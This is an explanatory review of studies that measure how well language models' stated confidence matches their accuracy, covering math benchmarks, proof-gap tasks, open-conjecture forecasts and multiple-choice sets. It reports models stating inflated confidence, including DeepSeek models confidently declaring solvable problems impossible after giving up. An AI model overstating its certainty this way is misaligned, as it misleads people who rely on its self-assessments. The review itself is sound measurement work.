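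The prompt may have widened these differences. It included a sample reply with a confidence of 80%, and for seven of the eight models, accuracy plus ECE is between 80% and 90%. A model that copied the 80% every time would have an ECE of 0.70 if it solved 10% of the problems and 0.12 if it solved 68%, which is close to the results for Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The sample reply could have pulled the models' confidence toward 80%, which would have hurt the calibration of the weakest models most. The models did not just copy the number, however, since their AUROC was well above 0.5.

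A two-turn prompt gave quite different results:

| Model | ECE, single prompt | ECE, two-turn prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.760 | 0.422 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.342 | 0.223 |
| DeepCoder-14B | 0.222 | 0.244 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.752 | 0.289 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.240 | 0.193 |
| Skywork-32B | 0.183 | 0.076 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.570 | 0.502 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.136 | 0.167 |

With this prompt, the larger instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 was clearly better calibrated than the smaller one, and distillation reduced ECE at 32B by only 0.10 instead of 0.51. Reasoning training still helped at every size, so the conclusion that it helps is fairly secure, but how much it helps depends heavily on how the researchers asked for confidence.

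Zeng and colleagues also suggest that distillation made errors harder to identify, but this seems to misread their results. They rely on the area under the precision-recall curve for wrong answers, which measures how well low confidence picks out errors. This area fell from 0.941 for the instruction-tuned model to 0.856 for the distilled model at 14B, and from 0.959 to 0.753 at 32B. But a random ordering of the answers scores about the same as the share that are wrong, which fell from 89% to 53% at 14B and from 90% to 34% at 32B. The instruction-tuned models therefore did barely better than chance, while the distilled models did much better than chance. AUROC, which does not depend on the share of wrong answers, rose with distillation at both sizes.

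DeepSeek-R1's AUROC of 0.942 is far higher than those for stated confidence on medical exams, most of which were between 0.5 and 0.7. The AIME's wide range of difficulty probably explains part of the gap. Its problems generally get harder from the first to the fifteenth, so a model can separate many right answers from wrong ones just by recognizing which problems are hard.

### One model on easier and harder problems

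Calibration can vary more between problem sets than between models. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) propose a training method to reduce overconfidence. Before applying it, they measured the calibration of several models, including Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. They tested this model on MATH-500, which contains 500 problems selected from MATH, and on two years each of the AMC and the AIME. On the smaller sets, they ran each problem four times and averaged the results.

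| Problem set | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | AUROC, stated confidence | ECE, token probability | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 82.8% | 0.115 | 0.566 | 0.075 | 0.743 |
| AMC 2023 | 61.8% | 0.370 | 0.567 | 0.204 | 0.832 |
| AMC 2024 | 43.3% | 0.492 | 0.627 | 0.329 | 0.759 |
| AIME 2024 | 25.8% | 0.534 | 0.674 | 0.461 | 0.750 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.3% | 0.665 | 0.612 | 0.486 | 0.796 |

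With the same model and prompt, the ECE of stated confidence was almost six times as high on AIME 2025 as on MATH-500. Accuracy was 64 points lower on AIME 2025, which has harder problems. If the model was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence fell by only about 10 points, from 94% to 85%, far less than its accuracy.

Much of the difference between the two AIME years could be due to chance, since each has only 30 problems.

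A single ECE for "mathematics" is therefore hard to interpret. Qwen3-8B had about the same ECE on MATH-500 as GPT-4o had on MedMCQA in the Charité study, and someone who saw only the MATH-500 figure would greatly underestimate Qwen3-8B's overconfidence on harder problems. Differences in difficulty can also distort comparisons between models. If one researcher tests a small model on the AIME and another tests a large model on MATH, the large model will probably look better calibrated whether or not size improves calibration.

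Token probability did better than stated confidence on every set, on both ECE and AUROC, but the token-probability figures are harder to interpret. The formula in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a solution, which should make the model look underconfident on long solutions. The results show strong overconfidence, so the published figures probably come from some kind of average over the tokens instead.

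Asking for a confidence number may also have made the answers slightly worse. Accuracy was 1 to 6 points lower on all five sets when the model had to state its confidence. Zeng and colleagues found no such substantial effect, so the drop may be specific to this model or prompt.

Ma and colleagues also plotted reliability diagrams for models of several families and sizes, using the AMC problems from both years. Every model had an ECE above 0.3. At most confidence levels, accuracy was well below confidence, so the error was mainly overconfidence.

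Their appendix gives separate figures for two more models:

| Problem set | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B ECE | Qwen3-14B accuracy | Qwen3-14B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 0.481 | 89.3% | 0.068 |
| AMC 2023 | 8.9% | 0.635 | 65.7% | 0.189 |
| AMC 2024 | 7.8% | 0.670 | 57.8% | 0.267 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 0.710 | 32.5% | 0.476 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.645 | 25.0% | 0.452 |

Llama 3.1 8B solved none of the AIME 2025 problems. Its ECE was 64.5%, which equals its mean confidence because every answer was wrong. Qwen3-8B, a newer model of the same size, had a much lower ECE on MATH than Llama 3.1 8B because it solved about four times as many of the problems. Model generation and family can therefore greatly affect ECE even when size stays the same.

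Ma and colleagues don't say which confidence signal they used for the figures in the appendix, and whether Qwen3-14B was better calibrated than Qwen3-8B depends on it. If they used stated confidence, the larger model's ECE was lower on every set, by 0.05 to 0.23. If they used token probability, the differences were small, and the larger model did slightly worse on AIME 2024. Token probability seems more likely, because the 14B figures closely follow the 8B model's token-probability results. In that case, the larger model had only a modest advantage in calibration. Its accuracy was about 2 to 8 points higher.

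Another reason to give small differences in these tables little weight is that some of the reported values are inconsistent with each other. Ma and colleagues report a version of ECE that counts only the bins where the model was overconfident. By their definition, it can never exceed ordinary ECE, but in several cases it does. For example, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence on AIME 2024 has an ECE of 0.534 and an overconfidence-only value of 0.550.

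### Exams that are now too easy

The strongest models of late 2026 solve nearly all competition problems of this kind. On Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard, last updated in April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 98.1% and GPT-5.2 scored 96.9%. Vals AI no longer runs the exam on new models. In July 2026, models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The strongest models also make few errors on much harder collections. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a benchmark that includes research-level problems.

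Overconfidence is hard to measure in a model that is 98% accurate, because it can raise ECE to 0.02 at most. Such a model would make about one error on two years of the AIME, and AUROC would depend entirely on its confidence in that one answer. A low ECE on the AIME therefore shows that a frontier model is accurate, but gives almost no information about whether it would recognize a problem it could not solve. Testing that requires problems on which the model still fails fairly often.

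### Filling gaps in proofs

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, present a harder benchmark, ProofGrid, in which models write, check and repair proofs in simple formal notation and a program checks the results. They tested 24 models released from late 2024 to early 2026 and measured calibration on a task where models had to fill a gap in a proof.

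Each proof in this task is a chain of expressions. Every step rewrites part of the expression using one or two equations from a given list. As an invented example, suppose the list contains *f(x) = g(x, a)* and *g(b, a) = c*. A proof that *f(b) = c* goes from *f(b)* to *g(b, a)* by the first equation and then to *c* by the second. Given this proof without its middle expression, the model must restore the expression and name the equation that justifies it.

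The real problems are much larger. The 200 proofs averaged 19 steps, of which about 12 were missing, and the lists averaged 25 equations. The symbols have no meaning outside the problem, so a model cannot rely on mathematical facts it has memorized. In seven of the 200 problems, no valid steps could fill the gap, so the right response was an empty list.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou first asked the models to rate their confidence as a number between 0 and 1, but the models used only a few values, so the researchers switched to a scale from 1 to 5. To compute ECE, they converted the five levels to probabilities of 0.05, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.95. Their choice of probabilities affects the results. If a model used level 4 for answers to which it assigned a 90% probability of being right, the conversion would still count each of them as 75%.

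Only three models had an ECE below 0.2:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Error at the highest confidence level | Largest error at any level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 0.12 | 0.008 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

GPT-5.2's proofs were right about 95% of the time when it gave them its highest confidence rating, almost exactly the probability assigned to that level. Such close agreement is partly luck, because even if it had given 100 proofs that rating and its true accuracy were 95%, chance would typically move the measured accuracy by about 2 points. The result is still far better than for most models, whose accuracy differed most from the assigned probability at the two highest levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on about 83% of its top-rated proofs, although it solved many more problems overall.

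GPT-5.2's confidence was much less reliable below the top level, where accuracy at one level differed from the assigned probability by 50 points. That level held at most about a quarter of the model's answers, since a larger share would have pushed the model's ECE above 0.12. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the level with the 75-point error held at most about a sixth. Because these levels held so few answers, chance may partly explain their large errors. GPT-5.2's top rating was informative on this task, but its lower ratings could not safely be read as probabilities.

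The comparison also shows that accuracy does not guarantee good calibration. Gemini 3 Pro Preview solved 62% of the problems, about the same as GPT-5.2, but its ECE was 0.27, more than twice that of GPT-5.2. This difference must come from the confidence the two models stated. Claude Opus 4.5 solved far fewer problems than either but was nearly as well calibrated as GPT-5.2.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that good calibration does not emerge from scale and reasoning ability alone. Their results support this for reasoning ability, but the evidence on size is weaker because the developers of the best models do not publish parameter counts. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models in the test, solved 3% of the problems and was among the worst calibrated, but it is also much older than the best models. Arkoudas and Batzoglou think the three best-calibrated models almost certainly had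 some training that tied confidence to correctness. This is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence for it.

Some models were overconfident even when they gave up, because they treated their own failure as evidence that the problem was impossible. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each returned an empty list on more than 150 solvable problems, which amounted to claiming that no solution existed. Their median confidence in this claim was 4 out of 5, yet in their explanations they often wrote that they had concluded this because the problem was complex and time was short. In one such case, Gemini 2.5 Pro instead wrote that it had failed to find a path and that one might exist, and gave a low confidence.

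### Forecasts for open conjectures

Open conjectures are harder still, and a model cannot have memorized their solutions because none exist. In November 2026, a team at Princeton and Rutgers published a test of OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*).

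On August 12, the model listed 100 conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. The researchers had asked for 50 lesser-known conjectures and 50 moderately well-known ones. The model gave a probability of success for each, then worked on them until September 1 with access to the literature, mathematical software and parallel copies of itself. The researchers accepted a solution only after a separate instance of the model had checked it, and a computer verified the proofs in Lean, a formal language for mathematics.

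Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13 of the 100 conjectures. Eight already had solutions before the model made its forecasts, including two that the model had solved while preparing the list. One of those two was that a weighted measure of the surface of a convex shape stays below 2 in any number of dimensions. The model found that the measure slightly exceeds 2 for a nine-dimensional cube. Three other conjectures were not clear true-or-false questions. For the last two, the model's answers relied on errors in how the list stated the problem, so they did not settle what the original mathematicians had asked.

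The model solved nine of the remaining 87 conjectures, or 10.3%. Its mean forecast was 61.7%, which would have meant about 54 solutions. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513, equal to the gap between the mean forecast and the success rate, because the model was overconfident in every confidence band.

| Forecast | Conjectures | Mean forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
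| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The exclusions made little difference. With all 100 conjectures and 13 solutions, ECE would have been 0.494.

The model solved nine open conjectures in three weeks, which is a considerable achievement, but before starting it had overestimated how many it would solve. This kind of overconfidence differs from giving a wrong answer on an exam, because the model did not present false proofs of the 78 conjectures it failed to solve. Good calibration on finished answers would not guarantee good forecasts, or the reverse.

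Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, make a related distinction between confidence in one particular answer and confidence that the model can solve a problem. Because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, each problem has some chance *μ* of success. If the model forecasts *s* and the outcome of an attempt is *y* (1 for success and 0 for failure), the expected squared error splits into two parts:

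$$E\bigl[(s-y)^2\bigr] = (s-\mu)^2 + \mu(1-\mu)$$

When a model forecasts whether it will solve a problem, its expected Brier score is the sum of the error in the forecast and the randomness of a single attempt, which remains even if the forecast is perfect. Yang and colleagues' results imply that on MATH-500, Qwen3-8B would average a Brier score of 0.054 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B would average 0.024 if each model's forecasts matched its exact chance of solving every problem.

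The Brier score on the conjectures was 0.351. By the same formula, if the average chance of success was 10.3%, randomness can account for at most 0.103 × 0.897 = 0.092 of that, so most of the score came from forecasts that were too high. Forecasting 50% for every conjecture would have scored 0.25, and forecasting 10% would have scored about 0.09.

The way the model chose the problems complicates the result. Every forecast had to be at least 50%, so with a success rate of 10%, the mean forecast had to exceed the success rate by at least 40 points. The design also did not test the model's judgment about the conjectures it rated lower and left off the list.

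Selection can make overconfidence look more general than it is. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 1,000 conjectures. It forecasts 5% for 900 of them and 55% for the other 100, so its mean forecast is 10%, which matches its chance of success. But a researcher who tests only the 100 with forecasts above 50% will find a gap of 45 points, because that sample leaves out every forecast that was too low. Khaitan and colleagues' figures therefore do not show how overconfident ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra is on open conjectures in general.

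The high forecasts are still a failure of calibration, which has to hold at every level of confidence. A mathematician who asked the model for promising problems would get this kind of list and be badly misled by its probabilities.

The forecasts were more useful for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four (24%) of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 75%, and five (7%) of the other 70. Selection probably lowered the AUROC, because the list left out the conjectures that the model considered unpromising, which are likely to be the easiest to tell apart from the ones it could solve.

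However, the evidence for the ranking is weak because there were only nine solutions, some of them closely related. Two came from one argument about magnetic fields and three from another about the local structure of surfaces, so the nine solutions represent only about six independent successes. When Khaitan and colleagues took such groups into account, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 expected from chance. The model may also have spent more effort on the conjectures it rated as promising, which could have made its forecasts look better at ranking than they were.

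The failures suggest that the forecasts were high partly because the model repeatedly treated a promising reduction as a nearly complete proof. It forecast an 85% chance of proving that a certain curved surface has index four, where the index counts the independent ways in which small changes can reduce the surface's area. It reduced the problem to the signs of two explicit quantities but could not establish them. The only conjecture with a 90% forecast also reduced to inequalities that the model could not prove. Outdated knowledge of the literature contributed too, since the model listed as open five conjectures that mathematicians had already settled.

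## What a larger model changes and what it leaves alone

On medical exams and competition problems, larger models usually had lower calibration error, mostly because they gave better answers. Studies with other kinds of questions point to the same cause. As models grow, accuracy rises a lot and stated confidence hardly changes, so the wide gap between them narrows only on questions that the larger model can answer.

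### Evidence that size helps

ConfidenceBench, by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, has 200 private multiple-choice questions of four kinds. Some need spatial reasoning, such as working out where a marble ends up after it is put in a mug with a hole in the bottom and the mug is turned over. Others need precise arithmetic or ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest can't be answered without direct access to the facts, such as the color of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen commercial models answered each question three times and gave a probability that their answer was right.

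In every family, the larger model of a generation had the lower (better) Brier score. The developers do not publish model sizes, so this comparison uses product names as a proxy. Each cell gives the larger model's figure first.

| Larger and smaller model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | 76.0%, 69.0% | 0.103, 0.145 | 0.069, 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 | 74.5%, 70.8% | 0.149, 0.183 | 0.141, 0.110 |
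| Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 67.3%, 57.8% | 0.191, 0.251 | 0.124, 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Flash-Lite | 82.7%, 55.3% | 0.103, 0.367 | 0.086, 0.344 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash | 69.4%, 60.6% | 0.213, 0.227 | 0.198, 0.188 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini | 76.6%, 72.1% | 0.117, 0.131 | 0.067, 0.091 |
| GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano | 72.1%, 70.5% | 0.131, 0.133 | 0.091, 0.083 |

The difference was largest for Gemini 3.1. Flash-Lite scored about twice the random-guessing baseline of 0.1875. Both Gemini 2.5 models did better despite being older, so a recent release date did not make up for Flash-Lite's small size.

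The ECE results are less consistent, because the smaller model had the lower ECE in three of the seven pairs. Two of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs, but in the third, Sonnet 4.5 had a clearly lower ECE than Opus 4.5. Good calibration also did not require high accuracy. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 70.5% right, with a Brier score of 0.105 and an ECE of 0.053, and no model had an ECE that low.

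Open models provide broader evidence, with known sizes. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro. The models ranged from 0.6B to 671B parameters. In the Qwen3 family, where the training was similar at every size, ECE fell at each step up, whichever signal the researchers used. These are the results with reasoning mode off:

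| Model | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, token probability | ECE, sample agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.8% | 0.663 | 0.579 | 0.334 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.9% | 0.499 | 0.539 | 0.299 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9% | 0.370 | 0.418 | 0.258 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.7% | 0.320 | 0.363 | 0.226 |
| Qwen3-14B | 63.2% | 0.266 | 0.292 | 0.178 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.7% | 0.228 | 0.149 | 0.082 |

The figures for the smallest models are the least reliable because Tao and colleagues excluded replies that did not follow the required format, up to 5,000 of about 12,000 for Qwen3-0.6B. But the trend is too steady for these exclusions to explain it, and the ECE of stated confidence also fell with size in the Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was a small exception, with a slightly higher ECE than GPT-4.1-mini (0.176 against 0.168) even though it was more accurate (79% against 76%).

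In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) measured overconfidence differently, by asking eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness. For each question, the model gave an estimate and an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time. An overconfident model gives intervals that are too narrow, so they contain the true value less often than that.

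No model's intervals contained the true value more than 44% of the time. Larger models did better than smaller ones in the same family. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6%, compared with 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.2 reached 20.0%, compared with 14.8% for a smaller GPT-5 model. Hobor and colleagues inferred the relative sizes from the product names.

Better estimates could explain much of Opus's advantage over Haiku. Opus's median error was about 23% of the true value, and Haiku's was about 90%. Suppose the true value is 40%, and each model gives an interval of 10 points on either side of its estimate. An estimate that is 23% too low is about 31%, so the interval runs from 21% to 41% and contains the true value. An estimate that is 90% too low is 4%, so the interval reaches only 14%. Both intervals are equally wide, so the larger model does better here because its estimate is closer, not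 because it is more cautious. Even so, Opus's intervals missed the true value 57% of the time, when they should have missed it 5% of the time.

The view that size helps is fairly recent. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that larger image classifiers were worse calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues gave a more hopeful account of language models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) cites that paper as evidence that models trained only to predict text can be well calibrated.

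Zhu and colleagues then tested the effect of size with Pythia, a set of eight base models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight were trained on the same text in the same order, so they differ little except in size. On MMLU, every model was only slightly more accurate than chance, but ECE fell with each increase in size because the larger models assigned lower probabilities to their answers. However, the models people use have been post-trained, and their stated confidence behaves differently.

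### Accuracy rises towards a fixed confidence

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5B to 14B parameters. The questions were general, not medical or mathematical, and came from ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. Each model gave an option letter and a confidence from 0 to 100.

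In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always chose the first option would have got full marks. Shen therefore shuffled the options before testing the models.

Median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both sets. Accuracy varied far more, as the Qwen2.5 results show:

| Model | ARC-Challenge accuracy | ARC-Challenge ECE | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE |
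|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 22.4% | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 42.9% | 0.412 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 59.0% | 0.389 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 69.2% | 0.211 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 78.5% | 0.129 |

Shen concludes that calibration improves with size because accuracy rises towards a fixed level of confidence, not because larger models hedge more. The table supports this, since accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose by 58 points from the smallest model to the largest, while ECE fell by 47. If the larger models had also become more cautious, ECE should have fallen by more than accuracy rose. It fell by less, which suggests that their mean confidence was slightly higher.

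In one step, from 1.5B to 3B, calibration on ARC-Challenge got worse even though accuracy rose by 8.5 points. ECE rose from 0.210 to 0.229, probably because the model's stated confidence increased by more than its accuracy.

Confidence varied much less than accuracy, ranging from 0.80 to 1.00 while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. But calling confidence "fixed" is a slight exaggeration, because a model that is right 90% of the time is 10 points underconfident at 0.80 and 10 points overconfident at 1.00.

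The MMLU-Pro results show the same pattern at larger sizes. Across the six Qwen3 models, accuracy rose from 25% to 70%, but the upper limit on mean stated confidence (accuracy plus ECE) stayed between 90% and 93%.

An example shows how fixed confidence affects the usual measures. Suppose two models both output 92% confidence on every question. The smaller one is right 60% of the time and the larger one 90% of the time, so the gaps between their confidence and accuracy are 0.32 and 0.02. If the larger model then takes a harder test, still outputs 92%, and is right 55% of the time, its gap grows to 0.37.

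| Model and test | Accuracy | Gap and ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, first test | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Larger model, first test | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Larger model, harder test | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

On the first test, the larger model looks almost perfectly calibrated, but it states 92% confidence in every answer, so its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. On the harder test, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is larger than the smaller model's gap on the first test. A hospital or school that chose the larger model for its low ECE on the first test would have no warning of that gap.

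### Why harder questions bring the gap back

People's confidence also responds too little to difficulty. Psychologists have known since the 1970s about the hard-easy effect, the tendency to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it falls by less than accuracy does when questions get harder.

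Testing for this effect in language models requires questions that differ in difficulty but in little else. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval for this purpose. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model estimates the age at which the person will die and the probability that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the true age.

Actuarial tables from the US Social Security Administration give the true probability for each guess. For a guess of age *k* and a margin of *r* years, it is

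$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that the person lives to age *i* and $q_i$ is the chance that someone of that age and sex dies before the next birthday. A narrow margin makes the question hard and a wide one makes it easy. Even the best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time on average.

When the margin widened from one year to 20, the true probability rose from 9.6% to 92.0%, but the eleven models' average stated confidence rose only from 34.2% to 80.5%. The models were therefore about 25 points overconfident on the hardest questions and about 12 points underconfident on the easiest.

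Michael and colleagues also calculated a slope for each model, which measures how much its overconfidence increased with difficulty. A slope of 0 would mean that confidence fully followed difficulty. For a model that guesses as well as possible, a slope of 1 would mean that confidence did not respond to difficulty at all. The slope was 0.94 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.87 for Llama 3.1 70B, so almost nine times as many parameters made little difference. The five reasoning models did much better, averaging 0.17. Some of them had probably memorized parts of the actuarial tables, but the hard-easy effect remained when the researchers kept only answers that showed no sign of memorization.

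Five other tests of the same two Llama models show separately how size affected accuracy and confidence. The arrows run from the 8B model to the 70B model.

| Question set | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 91.1% → 95.4% | 94.5% → 94.7% | +3.5 → −0.7 |
| SAT reading | 83.8% → 91.9% | 85.5% → 85.8% | +1.7 → −6.1 |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 69.3% → 78.6% | 86.0% → 90.6% | +16.7 → +12.0 |
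| HaluEval (judging given answers) | 52.1% → 52.1% | 71.2% → 63.7% | +19.1 → +11.6 |
| LifeEval | 48.4% → 53.5% | 59.9% → 72.0% | +11.5 → +18.5 |
| Law school logic puzzles | 33.7% → 38.4% | 88.8% → 89.5% | +55.1 → +51.2 |

On the science questions, the reading test and the logic puzzles, mean confidence changed by less than one point. What happened to the gap depended on how much accuracy improved and where it started. On the reading test, accuracy rose past the model's confidence, so the larger model was underconfident. On the logic puzzles, the larger model was still right only 38% of the time and was 51 points too confident. (That set has only 86 questions, but chance cannot explain a gap of that size.)

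HaluEval is an exception. There, the models judged answers that the researchers supplied, about half of them false, rather than answering questions themselves. Accuracy was therefore the same for every model, and only confidence could differ. The larger model's confidence was 7.5 points lower, an improvement that better answers cannot explain.

On LifeEval, however, the larger model was more overconfident than the smaller one. Its accuracy was 5 points higher, but its confidence was 12 points higher. No model can be very accurate on LifeEval, because nobody can know when a stranger will die. The same may be true of some medical questions, such as how long a particular patient will survive. To be well calibrated on such questions, a larger model has to state lower confidence, because it cannot raise its accuracy enough.

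### Confidence that stays near 100%

The clearest opposing measurement is in *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026). They trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 32B parameters, with a form of self-distillation. One copy of the model, the teacher, is given a correct example answer, and the other copy is trained to produce similar output without that answer. After this training, mean stated confidence was close to 1.0 at every size. The 0.6B model reported a confidence of 1.0 although it failed on nearly half of its tasks.

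Zhang and colleagues call the persistence of overconfidence in larger models a "Scaling Law of Miscalibration". They found that confidence stays near 1.0 as models grow, which does not show that calibration gets worse with size, despite the name. Even with confidence fixed at 1, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks whenever a larger model makes fewer errors, as it did in Shen's experiment. The two studies found the same thing, but Shen described it as an improvement in calibration, while Zhang and colleagues described it as confidence failing to change with size.

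They also tested 12 leading models from 2025 and early 2026 on multiple-choice chemistry questions. These are nine of them:

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6% | 1.000 | 0.424 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% | 0.984 | 0.365 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62.9% | 0.989 | 0.360 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.9% | 0.997 | 0.278 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.3% | 0.608 | 0.106 |
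| Qwen3.5-397B | 71.4% | 0.929 | 0.214 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.4% | 0.874 | 0.155 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 0.802 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.8% | 0.838 | 0.027 |

In both Gemini generations, the larger model had a lower expected calibration error (ECE), although all four Gemini models stated nearly 100% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 9 points more accurate than Flash-Lite, and its ECE was 8 points lower. Across all 12 models, the more accurate ones tended to have a lower ECE, with a correlation of −0.87 calculated from the published figures. This is hard to reconcile with a law of miscalibration.

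Zhang and colleagues are right, however, that capability alone does not make a model's confidence match its accuracy. Qwen3.5-397B, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 all answered between 71% and 73% of questions correctly, but their ECEs ranged from 0.08 to 0.28. Differences in accuracy cannot explain that range, so it must come from how each developer's models state confidence. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were about equally accurate, but their mean confidence differed by 38 points. Choosing a different developer could change calibration more than choosing a larger model from the same developer.

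Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a model's confidence can vary instead of staying near a fixed high level. Its mean confidence on the chemistry questions matched its accuracy of 84%. On ConfidenceBench, where it got 76% right, it was somewhat underconfident on all four kinds of question, so its mean confidence was lower than on chemistry. This suggests that its confidence responds to difficulty, though two sets of questions are limited evidence. Anthropic publishes neither the model's size nor the details of its training, so it is unclear which of them explains the result.

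### Better answers or better confidence

ConfidenceBench and the self-distillation experiment mostly measure different things, although the first seems to suggest that size helps and the second that it does not. The self-distillation result concerns only confidence. ConfidenceBench's Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it can improve even when confidence has not changed.

We can estimate how much of the improvement on ConfidenceBench came from better answers. If the smaller model gets a question wrong and the larger model gets it right, both with 90% confidence, the squared error falls by 0.80, from 0.81 to 0.01. A 10-point lead in accuracy would therefore lower the Brier score by 0.08. At 75% confidence, each correction lowers the squared error by only 0.50.

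| Larger and smaller model | Actual difference in Brier score | From accuracy alone, at 90% confidence | From accuracy alone, at 75% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | 0.042 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.019 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 0.060 | 0.076 | 0.048 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Flash-Lite | 0.264 | 0.219 | 0.137 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash | 0.014 | 0.070 | 0.044 |
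| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini | 0.014 | 0.036 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.008 |

On either assumption, better answers could account for at least half of the difference in every pair. This estimate is rough, because the models did not state the same confidence on every question. It also leaves room for some real improvement in Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence. Flash-Lite stated a confidence either close to 25% or between 80% and 100% for nearly all its answers, and its accuracy had little relation to its confidence.

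For Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, the larger model's advantage was smaller than its higher accuracy alone would produce. The way refusals were scored may have contributed. When a model refused to answer, ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave it a random answer with 25% confidence, which is well calibrated by design. GPT-5-nano refused 19% of the questions and GPT-5 refused 4%, mostly because they would not reproduce text from copyrighted books, so the rule improved the smaller model's calibration more.

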